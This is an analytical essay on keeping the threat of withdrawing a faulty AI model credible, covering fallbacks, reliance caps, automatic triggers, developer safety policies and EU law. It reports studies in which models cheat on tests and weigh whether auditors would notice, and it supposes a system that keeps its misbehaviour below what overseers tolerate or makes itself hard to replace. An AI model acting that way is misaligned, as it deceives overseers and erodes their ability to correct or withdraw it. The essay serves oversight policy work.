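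The warning had no statistically significant effect across the five models in the planned analysis after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Individual models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of attempts without the warning and 75% with it. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without it and 26 of 60 with it. The warning hardly changed how often models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google cheated, and two Claude models never cheated.

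A model's statements about punishment may be a poor guide to how it responds. Ozer and Nti also gave the models written dilemmas and asked them to imagine having human impulses. The DeepSeek and Alibaba models sometimes gave fear of getting caught as their main reason for refusing a shortcut, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the three that cheated less when an auditor was watching.

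A short instruction prevented cheating far better than the warning did. When the researchers told the models to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, and to report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But in about a third of the attempts in which a model cheated, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

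*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 model versions on the same tasks. Some attempts included a warning that agents that failed would be shut down and replaced. Cheating was the only way to pass every test, so a model that wanted to stay in service should have cheated more under this threat. The cheating rate was 61.4% with the threat and 64.7% without any pressure. Either the models did not believe the threat, or avoiding shutdown had little influence on them in such a short task.

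Agents may also fail to react when enforcement is empty. One study in *Guardrails Between Agents* let one organisation run the system that judged crimes, and let it cheat on behalf of its own agents. The organisation upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents, and all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing reports that had no effect. None proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. All the agents used Grok models, so agents using other models might have adapted better.

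### What a system could do with the leniency

An AI system that knew its overseers were reluctant to retrain or withdraw it could limit its misbehaviour to what they would tolerate, or make itself harder to replace so that they would tolerate more.

Training might teach a model to stay below a threshold even if the model never thought about its overseers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against a flawed grader that sometimes rewarded bad answers too highly. A more accurate grader audited some of the answers and penalised those that the flawed one had over-rewarded. In one version, an audit followed whenever the flawed grader's score exceeded a second grader's by a fixed margin. For slightly more answers than expected, the gap between the two scores was just below that margin. Tax economists look for the same pattern in reported incomes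 just below a threshold. Training may simply have favoured answers that escaped the penalty. If so, a model can exploit a gap in enforcement without understanding its situation or having long-term aims.

Wang and colleagues also varied the chance of an audit while keeping the average fine constant. Raising the chance from 2% to 20%, and cutting the fine to match, increased the win rate of the model's answers in comparisons by about four percentage points. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. For models that learned only from the fines they received, larger fines did not make up for rarer audits, although in theory they can.

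An agent that maintains a company's software could make itself harder to replace by leaving its code undocumented, storing data in unusual formats or advising against buying a rival product. A manager would struggle to tell this from ordinary poor work. This behavior could also arise without any plan, if a developer trained its models on a measure such as how often customers come back.

### What a developer gains

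A developer can benefit from weak enforcement by pursuing ordinary commercial goals. Selling its model quickly and building it into customers' work raises its earnings and also makes withdrawal less likely.

Suppose a safeguard costs 30 and would prevent a fault that auditors are certain to find. Withdrawal would cost the developer 100. While the model has few users, the regulator would withdraw it half the time, so the developer expects to lose 50 without the safeguard and pays for it. Once many customers depend on the model, the chance of withdrawal falls to 10%, which cuts the expected loss to 10 and makes the safeguard no longer worth buying.

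But a developer with more customers also has more to lose. If withdrawal would now cost it 400, a 10% chance of withdrawal is an expected loss of 40, and the safeguard is again worth its cost. This resembles the charter value effect in banking.

AI developers have not gone through anything comparable to the German savings banks' loss of their guarantee, and nobody has measured whether any developer tests less because it expects leniency.

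A developer may also expect the government to bear part of the cost of a disaster, a problem known as charity hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines this problem in the AI industry. A government cannot convincingly promise not to rescue an essential industry or the victims of a catastrophe, and it often charges nothing in advance for this protection. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

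Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $250 million of harm a year on average, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would take it. If the government would pay for $20 billion of the harm, the precaution would save the developer only $150 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer would not take it.

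Trout argued that charity hazard would arise in AI only if a disaster were large enough to require an emergency response and the industry seemed essential to the economy or national security. Trout thought that AI could cause disasters that large and that governments increasingly saw the industry as essential.

A government might help the company without bailing it out, by containing the damage, compensating victims, or offering the company generous loans and contracts afterwards. In each case, the company avoids part of the cost of its own accident.

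A developer may get less help than this suggests. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and concluded that the government had given the companies responsible little charity, although they had relied on its emergency services. A disaster might also turn the public against the industry. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a backlash cut US nuclear companies' profits and slowed their expansion. Trout noted that the more a developer expects such a backlash, the less charity it should expect.

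### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company, which was then valued at $500 billion. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no bailout, and Sam Altman backed away from the idea of a backstop.

The essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from being rescued. The impression reassures investors and partners who might otherwise worry about a crash. It also gives politicians a reason to keep helping with data centres, permits and copyright. On this view, Friar's remark was a mistake because it forced the government to rule out a rescue that investors had been free to assume.

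The essay gives three reasons to doubt that a rescue would come:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their share price. US carmakers employed many voters in an important state, and the aircraft maker Lockheed, rescued in 1971, built weapons. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would itself cast doubt on AI's strategic value.
- Other companies could take over much of what a failed developer left behind, such as its staff and data centres. Much of the planned spending also consists of promises to buy things that nobody has built yet.
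- AI companies are unpopular, so a bailout could cost a president votes.

These are good reasons to doubt that one company's investors would be rescued. They are weaker if the whole industry is in trouble, and the essay concedes that OpenAI's failure could bring down other AI companies.

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector too big to fail. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* that Schmid wanted policymakers to start discussing the industry's effect on the whole economy. By then, large technology companies had committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI spending, and many of the companies involved had invested in one another.

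Schmid was concerned about investment, not reliance on the models. A crash could ruin lenders even if hardly anyone used AI at work, and hospitals could depend on a model whose developer was too small to matter to the financial system.

### An indispensable company and an indispensable model

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running and that users' data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

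If the sale goes through, the company will have failed while most of its users keep the service. A government that needs a model to stay in use does not have to save the company that made it. It could find someone else to run the model and let the owners lose their money. A company can also withdraw a model and stay in business, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

The possibility of a sale weakens the case for expecting a rescue, but a sale does not fix a faulty model, because the new owner takes over the faults along with the customers. A sale also needs a buyer who thinks the service is worth running, and there might not be one for a model that is very expensive to operate, however many hospitals rely on it.

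### What users do when they expect no withdrawal

Customers who expect a model to stay in service have less reason to pay for a backup. Suppose a backup costs a company 10 a year, and a withdrawal would cost it 200 without the backup and 40 with it. The backup saves 160 if the model is withdrawn, so it is worth buying only if the chance of withdrawal is above about 6% a year. A company that puts the chance at 2% will not buy it.

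Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose there are 100 companies like this one and a regulator that would gain 10,000 by withdrawing a faulty model. If every company has a backup, withdrawal costs them 4,000 in total and the regulator goes ahead. If none does, it costs them 20,000 and the regulator holds back. Companies that expect the regulator to be firm have reason to keep backups, which make withdrawal possible, while companies that expect leniency have less reason to keep them, which makes leniency more likely.

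No single company can change this outcome. If one buys a backup and the other 99 do not, a withdrawal would still cost 19,840, and the regulator would still hold back. That company has paid for protection against a withdrawal that the other companies' lack of backups has made unlikely. The same thing happens in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

Customers have other reasons to keep an alternative, including outages, price rises and planned retirements. Expecting leniency may therefore do the most harm where a backup is useful only if the main system is withdrawn. An example is a second system that a hospital would have to certify and train its staff to use.

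Users may also gain from the misconduct. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, a model that ignored the regulation saved the company $2,400 on one order. The researchers also found that a manager's request to save money could lead models to stop following the regulation. A manager who noticed the violation might see little reason to report it. Overseers who rely on customers to report faults will hear mostly about those that cost the customers money.

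### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A model has no shareholders or creditors, so a financial penalty has to fall on the developer, which may not know why the model misbehaved. Models also don't borrow, so their overseers can't watch for rising interest rates, which warn bank regulators that lenders think a bank has become riskier.

Developers can also copy a model exactly, so if a regulator withdraws one by mistake, the developer can restart it from a stored copy. Nobody could rebuild Arthur Andersen after the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. Being able to restart a model should make overseers more willing to act on incomplete evidence, though it would not compensate customers for the disruption. Copying also spreads faults, because every copy of a model has the same tendencies, unlike two banks with different managers. Ozer and colleagues noted that a version that cheats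 in 13% of tasks and has millions of users may do more harm than one that cheats in 90% and has few.

Most important, a developer can try to train a model that would not exploit leniency, whereas a bank regulator cannot change a banker's ambitions. Newer models sometimes behave much better. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of Ozer and colleagues' tasks, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in only 2%. The researchers could not tell what caused the difference. The two are separate models, and newer ones may be better at recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues warned that training can teach a model what its graders reward without changing what it pursues. Such a model could pass its developer's tests and still exploit lenient overseers once deployed.

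## What could keep the threat credible?

An overseer withdraws a faulty model when the loss from withdrawing it, C, is less than the future harm this would prevent, F, plus the value of being believed next time, R. Proposals to keep the threat credible change different parts of this comparison. A backup system lowers C for a model that people already depend on, and a limit on how much of a service can run on one model keeps C from rising as high. An automatic trigger takes the decision away from the people who would otherwise make it. A published promise raises R, because breaking it damages the overseer's reputation.

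### Fallbacks for critical services

Hospitals keep generators in case the power fails. A regulator could similarly require any critical service that runs on an AI model to have a *fallback*, meaning a tested way to switch the model off and carry on with something weaker but more trustworthy. That might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

Suppose thousands of companies use a model to monitor their networks for intruders, and its developer receives credible evidence that copies of the model are helping the intruders. If the developer has an older model ready, with prompts that engineers adapted and tested months earlier, it can send the companies' requests there the same evening. Human analysts can monitor the networks more closely until the developer finds the cause. Without such a fallback, the developer would have to keep running a model it can't trust or leave the companies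 with no model monitoring their networks.

The developer would have to keep the older model ready and reserve computing capacity for it, though it would not need enough for every user. If critical services make up 5% of a model's traffic, capacity for that 5% could prevent much of the damage while less urgent uses, such as editing emails, wait. Developers would probably oppose the rule because reserved chips would bring in no revenue. Customers might oppose it too if their foreign competitors did not have to pay for a fallback.

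A fallback can also fail when someone needs it. The older model may share the fault, or the customer may have changed its software since the last test. If attackers find the older model easier to fool, they might try to trigger a switch to it.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advised organisations to have a plan. A legal requirement to have one would reach companies that ignore this advice because they expect no withdrawal. It would also reduce the total disruption from a withdrawal, which one company's backup would barely change.

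Companies can lower their own withdrawal costs in other ways, the first of which the Pentagon adopted after its dispute with Anthropic.

| Measure | How it helps | What it costs | Who might resist | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several suppliers | A second model has already passed security and legal checks | Duplicate testing; smaller discounts | The main supplier | Both models have the same fault or use the same data centre |
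| Portable prompts and data | Engineers can move instructions, documents and training examples to another model | Extra design work; doing without one supplier's special features | Developers that profit when customers find it hard to leave | The new model interprets the same prompts differently |
| Retained human skill | Staff can do the most urgent work themselves | Wages, and slower work on days without AI | Managers who bought AI to reduce staff | Too few people remain to handle the full load |
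| Rehearsed switch-offs | Staff discover missing steps before an emergency | Lost output during each rehearsal | Managers with output targets | A rehearsal on a quiet day makes the organisation look better prepared than it is |

Rehearsals also give the overseer evidence about C. If a company says it needs six weeks to replace a model but did it in four days during a rehearsal, a regulator can discount the claim. A hospital could begin rehearsing without risk to patients by having staff do a sample of the work unaided while the model keeps running.

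Customers who rehearse separately can't learn what would happen if thousands of them moved to the same substitute in one week. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that a failure in one component does not spread through the whole system. A model's main users could similarly rehearse its withdrawal together, although they would have to share details of their systems with one another or with a regulator.

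### What a fallback buys

Suppose withdrawing a model costs 20, and a fallback costing 1 a year would lower the cost of withdrawal to 4. With R at 1, the overseer would treat offences as follows.

| Future harm withdrawal would stop (F) | Benefit of withdrawal (F + R) | Without the fallback (C = 20) | With the fallback (C = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Tolerates it | Tolerates it |
| 5 | 6 | Tolerates it | Withdraws the model |
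| 12 | 13 | Tolerates it | Withdraws the model |
| 18 | 19 | Tolerates it | Withdraws the model |
| 30 | 31 | Withdraws the model | Withdraws the model |

The fallback makes withdrawal a credible punishment again for offences with an F of more than 3 but no more than 19. Offences with a lower F still call for a milder sanction. The overseer would have withdrawn the model anyway for offences with a higher F, but the fallback saves 16 each time.

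Whether a fallback is worth 1 a year depends on how often offences happen. Leaving R aside, if an offence with an F of 12 has a 20% chance of happening each year, an overseer without a fallback tolerates it and loses 2.4 a year on average. An overseer with a fallback withdraws the model, which loses 0.8 a year on average, and the fallback itself adds 1, for a total of 1.8. At a 10% chance, the totals are 1.2 without the fallback and 1.4 with it, so the fallback is worthwhile only if the renewed threat deters more than half of the offences. Since nobody has shown that such threats deter AI systems, the case for a fallback is strongest where offences are frequent or very harmful.

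A cheap fallback may also encourage a company to rely on the model more. If the company gives the model five times as much work and the withdrawal cost rises in proportion, C goes from 4 back to 20. Unless the fault also affects the added work, F stays the same and the overseer goes back to tolerating the fault. The company still gains from the extra use, but the fallback no longer makes the threat credible.

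The fallback may also fail to grow with the model's work. Ten clerks who could take over from a model in one department could not do so in five. A regulator could limit how much service may be lost after a switch-off, instead of asking only whether a backup exists. A company that expanded its use of the model would then have to expand its fallback. The regulator would need enough inspectors to check this every year.

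### Limiting reliance early

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the time to take precautions cheaply is limited. They spent a year studying AI in US critical infrastructure and concluded that companies were adopting it faster than they could protect themselves against its risks. AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Pendleton and colleagues also expect it to gradually replace human workers, which would leave people fewer chances to step in during a failure or reverse course afterwards.

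AI itself depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator that relies on a model could therefore lose it in a blackout, just when the operator is trying to restore power. The operator's fallback would have to work without the data centre.

Pendleton and colleagues compared the present to the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues thought the stakes were higher this time and varied by industry. If a model fails at a bank, a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert, but if an AI control system fails at a utility, people might lose power or water. The bank example understates the risk, since a model there might also block payments or misjudge loans, but the possible loss of power or water is a good reason to start with utilities.

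They mainly recommended applying established practices for making new technology resilient, and doing so now. They warned that as the models change and spread through critical systems, it will become difficult and prohibitively expensive to reverse course or fix problems. Their advice was addressed to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, and they thought the current boom in AI investment was strong enough to bear the cost. They also mentioned reflexive opposition to regulation in the United States and a widespread desire for technological dominance, either of which could delay new requirements.

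The recommendation follows from premise 2, that withdrawal becomes harder as dependence grows. But precautions are easiest to take early, when there is the least evidence of harm. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn a technology's effects only after it has become hard to change.

A stricter measure would cap the share of an essential service that can run on one model. For example, suppose an emergency line takes 1,000 calls an hour and has enough staff to answer 300. If one model answers all the calls and the regulator withdraws it, 700 callers an hour get no answer. Under a cap of 50%, two models would answer 500 calls each. If each could handle 700, the regulator could withdraw either one, and the other model and the staff could still answer every call.

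The service would pay for two systems and for capacity it seldom used. It would also have to give half its calls to its second-choice model. If that model sent one more caller in 100 to the wrong place than the first choice did, the cap would cause five more mistakes an hour in normal times. The leading developer would oppose the rule, and doctors who trusted its model more might too. Small services might be unable to run two systems.

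A cap could also create a false sense of security. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, so the regulator would have to check which model each one uses. Even two different models could share a fault, and if the regulator withdrew both, the staff would again have to handle 300 calls an hour on their own.

### Automatic triggers

A government could decide in advance what will happen after a given offence. For example, it could give a developer 24 hours to move critical customers to their fallbacks once two auditors confirm that the developer's model has falsified safety records. Nobody would have to make the decision during the crisis, so lobbying at that point would achieve less. US stock exchanges have a similar rule for panics, halting trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day.

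*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a far more drastic system of mechanical circuit breakers, with no internet connection, that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the internet and therefore to AI. Rosenfeld wanted neither governments nor AI companies to make the decision. Reluctance to shut AI down would no longer be a problem, but the breakers would stop other systems in hospitals and banks along with the dangerous model, so a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

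False alarms matter even for a narrow withdrawal trigger, because serious faults are probably rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models develop a fault in a given year, and a trigger catches nine of them but also trips for 50 of the 990 sound models. About 85% of its alarms (50 of 59) are then false.

| | Withdrawal costs 20 | Withdrawal costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from nine correct withdrawals | 720 | 864 |
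| Loss from 50 false alarms | 1,000 | 200 |
| Overall result | −280 | +664 |

The same trigger does more harm than good when withdrawal is disruptive, but more good than harm when customers have good fallbacks. A government that introduced triggers before fallbacks were in place would probably have to switch the triggers off after a few disruptive mistakes, making its later threats less believable.

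Requiring two tests to agree would reduce the false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of sound models and the tests' errors are independent, both will flag only two or three of the 990 sound models. Both would flag about eight of the 10 faulty models, compared with nine for a single test. The first automatic step could also be mild, such as requiring human approval for the model's riskiest actions. Withdrawal would then follow only if the developer had not explained the alarm within a week.

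Developers would resist a trigger that could make them lose a product overnight, and they often run the tests that would set it off. One developer has already described how this affected its judgement.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained something close to an automatic trigger. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a set threshold of dangerous capability and the required safeguards were not in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how this promise weakened. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version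 3.0 dropped the promise to pause in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. It also said that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The same problem applies to automatic triggers in general. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy relied on flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But flexible responses don't protect against a foreseeable change of mind, which is why Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

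Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still promises delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it "would strongly consider pausing".

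A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. A model that falsely marked complaints as settled would fall far short of that threshold. Both promises are also about delaying new work, and neither mentions withdrawing a model that customers already use.

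Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such commitments from AI companies. This resembles Kreps and Wilson's model, in which a single concession destroys a reputation.

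OpenAI had loosened its policy a year earlier. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new policy, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold. But the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

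That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and began to prepare a new version of the framework.

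Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Developers sometimes pause without a government order. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model to develop new protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic gave up time in a close race, which is some evidence that it takes the risks seriously. But no customer lost a service, because nobody depended on the model yet.

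### An independent authority

If a developer has a motive not to report a dangerous result, someone else could run the tests and decide how to respond. Many countries similarly leave interest rates to an independent central bank because they expect that a government facing an election would be tempted to break its promise of low inflation. An AI authority with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders would hear the same complaints from customers as a minister, but it would not lose revenue or votes by withdrawing a model.

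Such a body would need people who understand the most advanced models, and AI companies can pay them far more. Ministers might resist giving up control over an industry they consider strategic. Officials who expected to work for a developer later might become as reluctant as the developer to retrain or withdraw a system. A legislature could also overrule the authority in a crisis, so its independence would be least secure when withdrawing a system would cause the most disruption.

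Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause but outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators could give an authority evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. The speed limits would mostly restrain new models, and restraining new models is easier than withdrawing old ones.

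Several US bills would let officials order the use of an "AI kill switch", and in September 2026 California's governor issued an order to advance the creation of one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains why the authority to order its use is not enough. Someone might stop an AI system by blocking an internet address, cutting off access to the model, disconnecting one chip or closing a whole data centre. Different companies control these measures, and the broader ones do more collateral damage. Officials would need to know where the problem came from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and whom to contact.

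Cutting the power would be especially hard. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly, even if an AI system had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper criticised current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

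Colgan and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that a developer can no longer stop. A developer that is merely unwilling to stop a system is easier to deal with, because it still has the ability to shut the system down. But they noted that a developer might refuse for commercial or legal reasons, and that the realistic way to compel a private company is through the courts, which takes time.

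### What the law already provides

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public authority power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to enforce these powers, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026.

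Withdrawal is a last resort. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) described it as a measure for serious cases. In its guidance, the European Commission called informal talks with developers about compliance its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Binding commitments would be stronger than a company's own safety policy, which the company can rewrite.

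Starting with talks makes sense when a developer can repair the fault, but delay can weaken the threat of withdrawal. Suppose withdrawal would at first bring benefits of 12 and losses of 8, and growing use adds 1 to the losses each month. After four months of talks, withdrawal is no longer worthwhile. A fixed deadline would reduce what the developer could gain by prolonging the talks.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a withdrawal, but it does not require customers to prepare for one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires such preparation from banks, insurers and other financial firms. If a firm relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function, it must have an exit plan, test it, and identify alternatives. It must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier, though the law sets no cap on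 that dependence. These duties would normally cover an AI model that a bank used for such a function.

As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using a supplier that the EU has designated as critical. By law, they must first consider whether the order would endanger the firms' ability to keep operating. A tested exit plan reduces that danger.

The United Kingdom's regime for critical third parties, also in force since January 2025, puts more of the burden on the supplier. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must map and test its important services and prepare for an orderly end to them. The regulators can ban it from serving financial firms, but the threat of a ban is least credible against such a supplier because the financial system might not cope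 without it.

The British and European rules for suppliers cover finance, so a hospital or water company that depends on the same model may have no comparable exit plan. Even in finance, a written plan may not survive a crisis, as Credit Suisse's did not in 2023. Exit plans that look sound individually may also fail when many firms use them at once. If 40 banks name the same substitute and its developer has spare capacity for only ten, 30 of the plans will not work. A regulator that collects all 40 plans can see this problem, but a single bank cannot.
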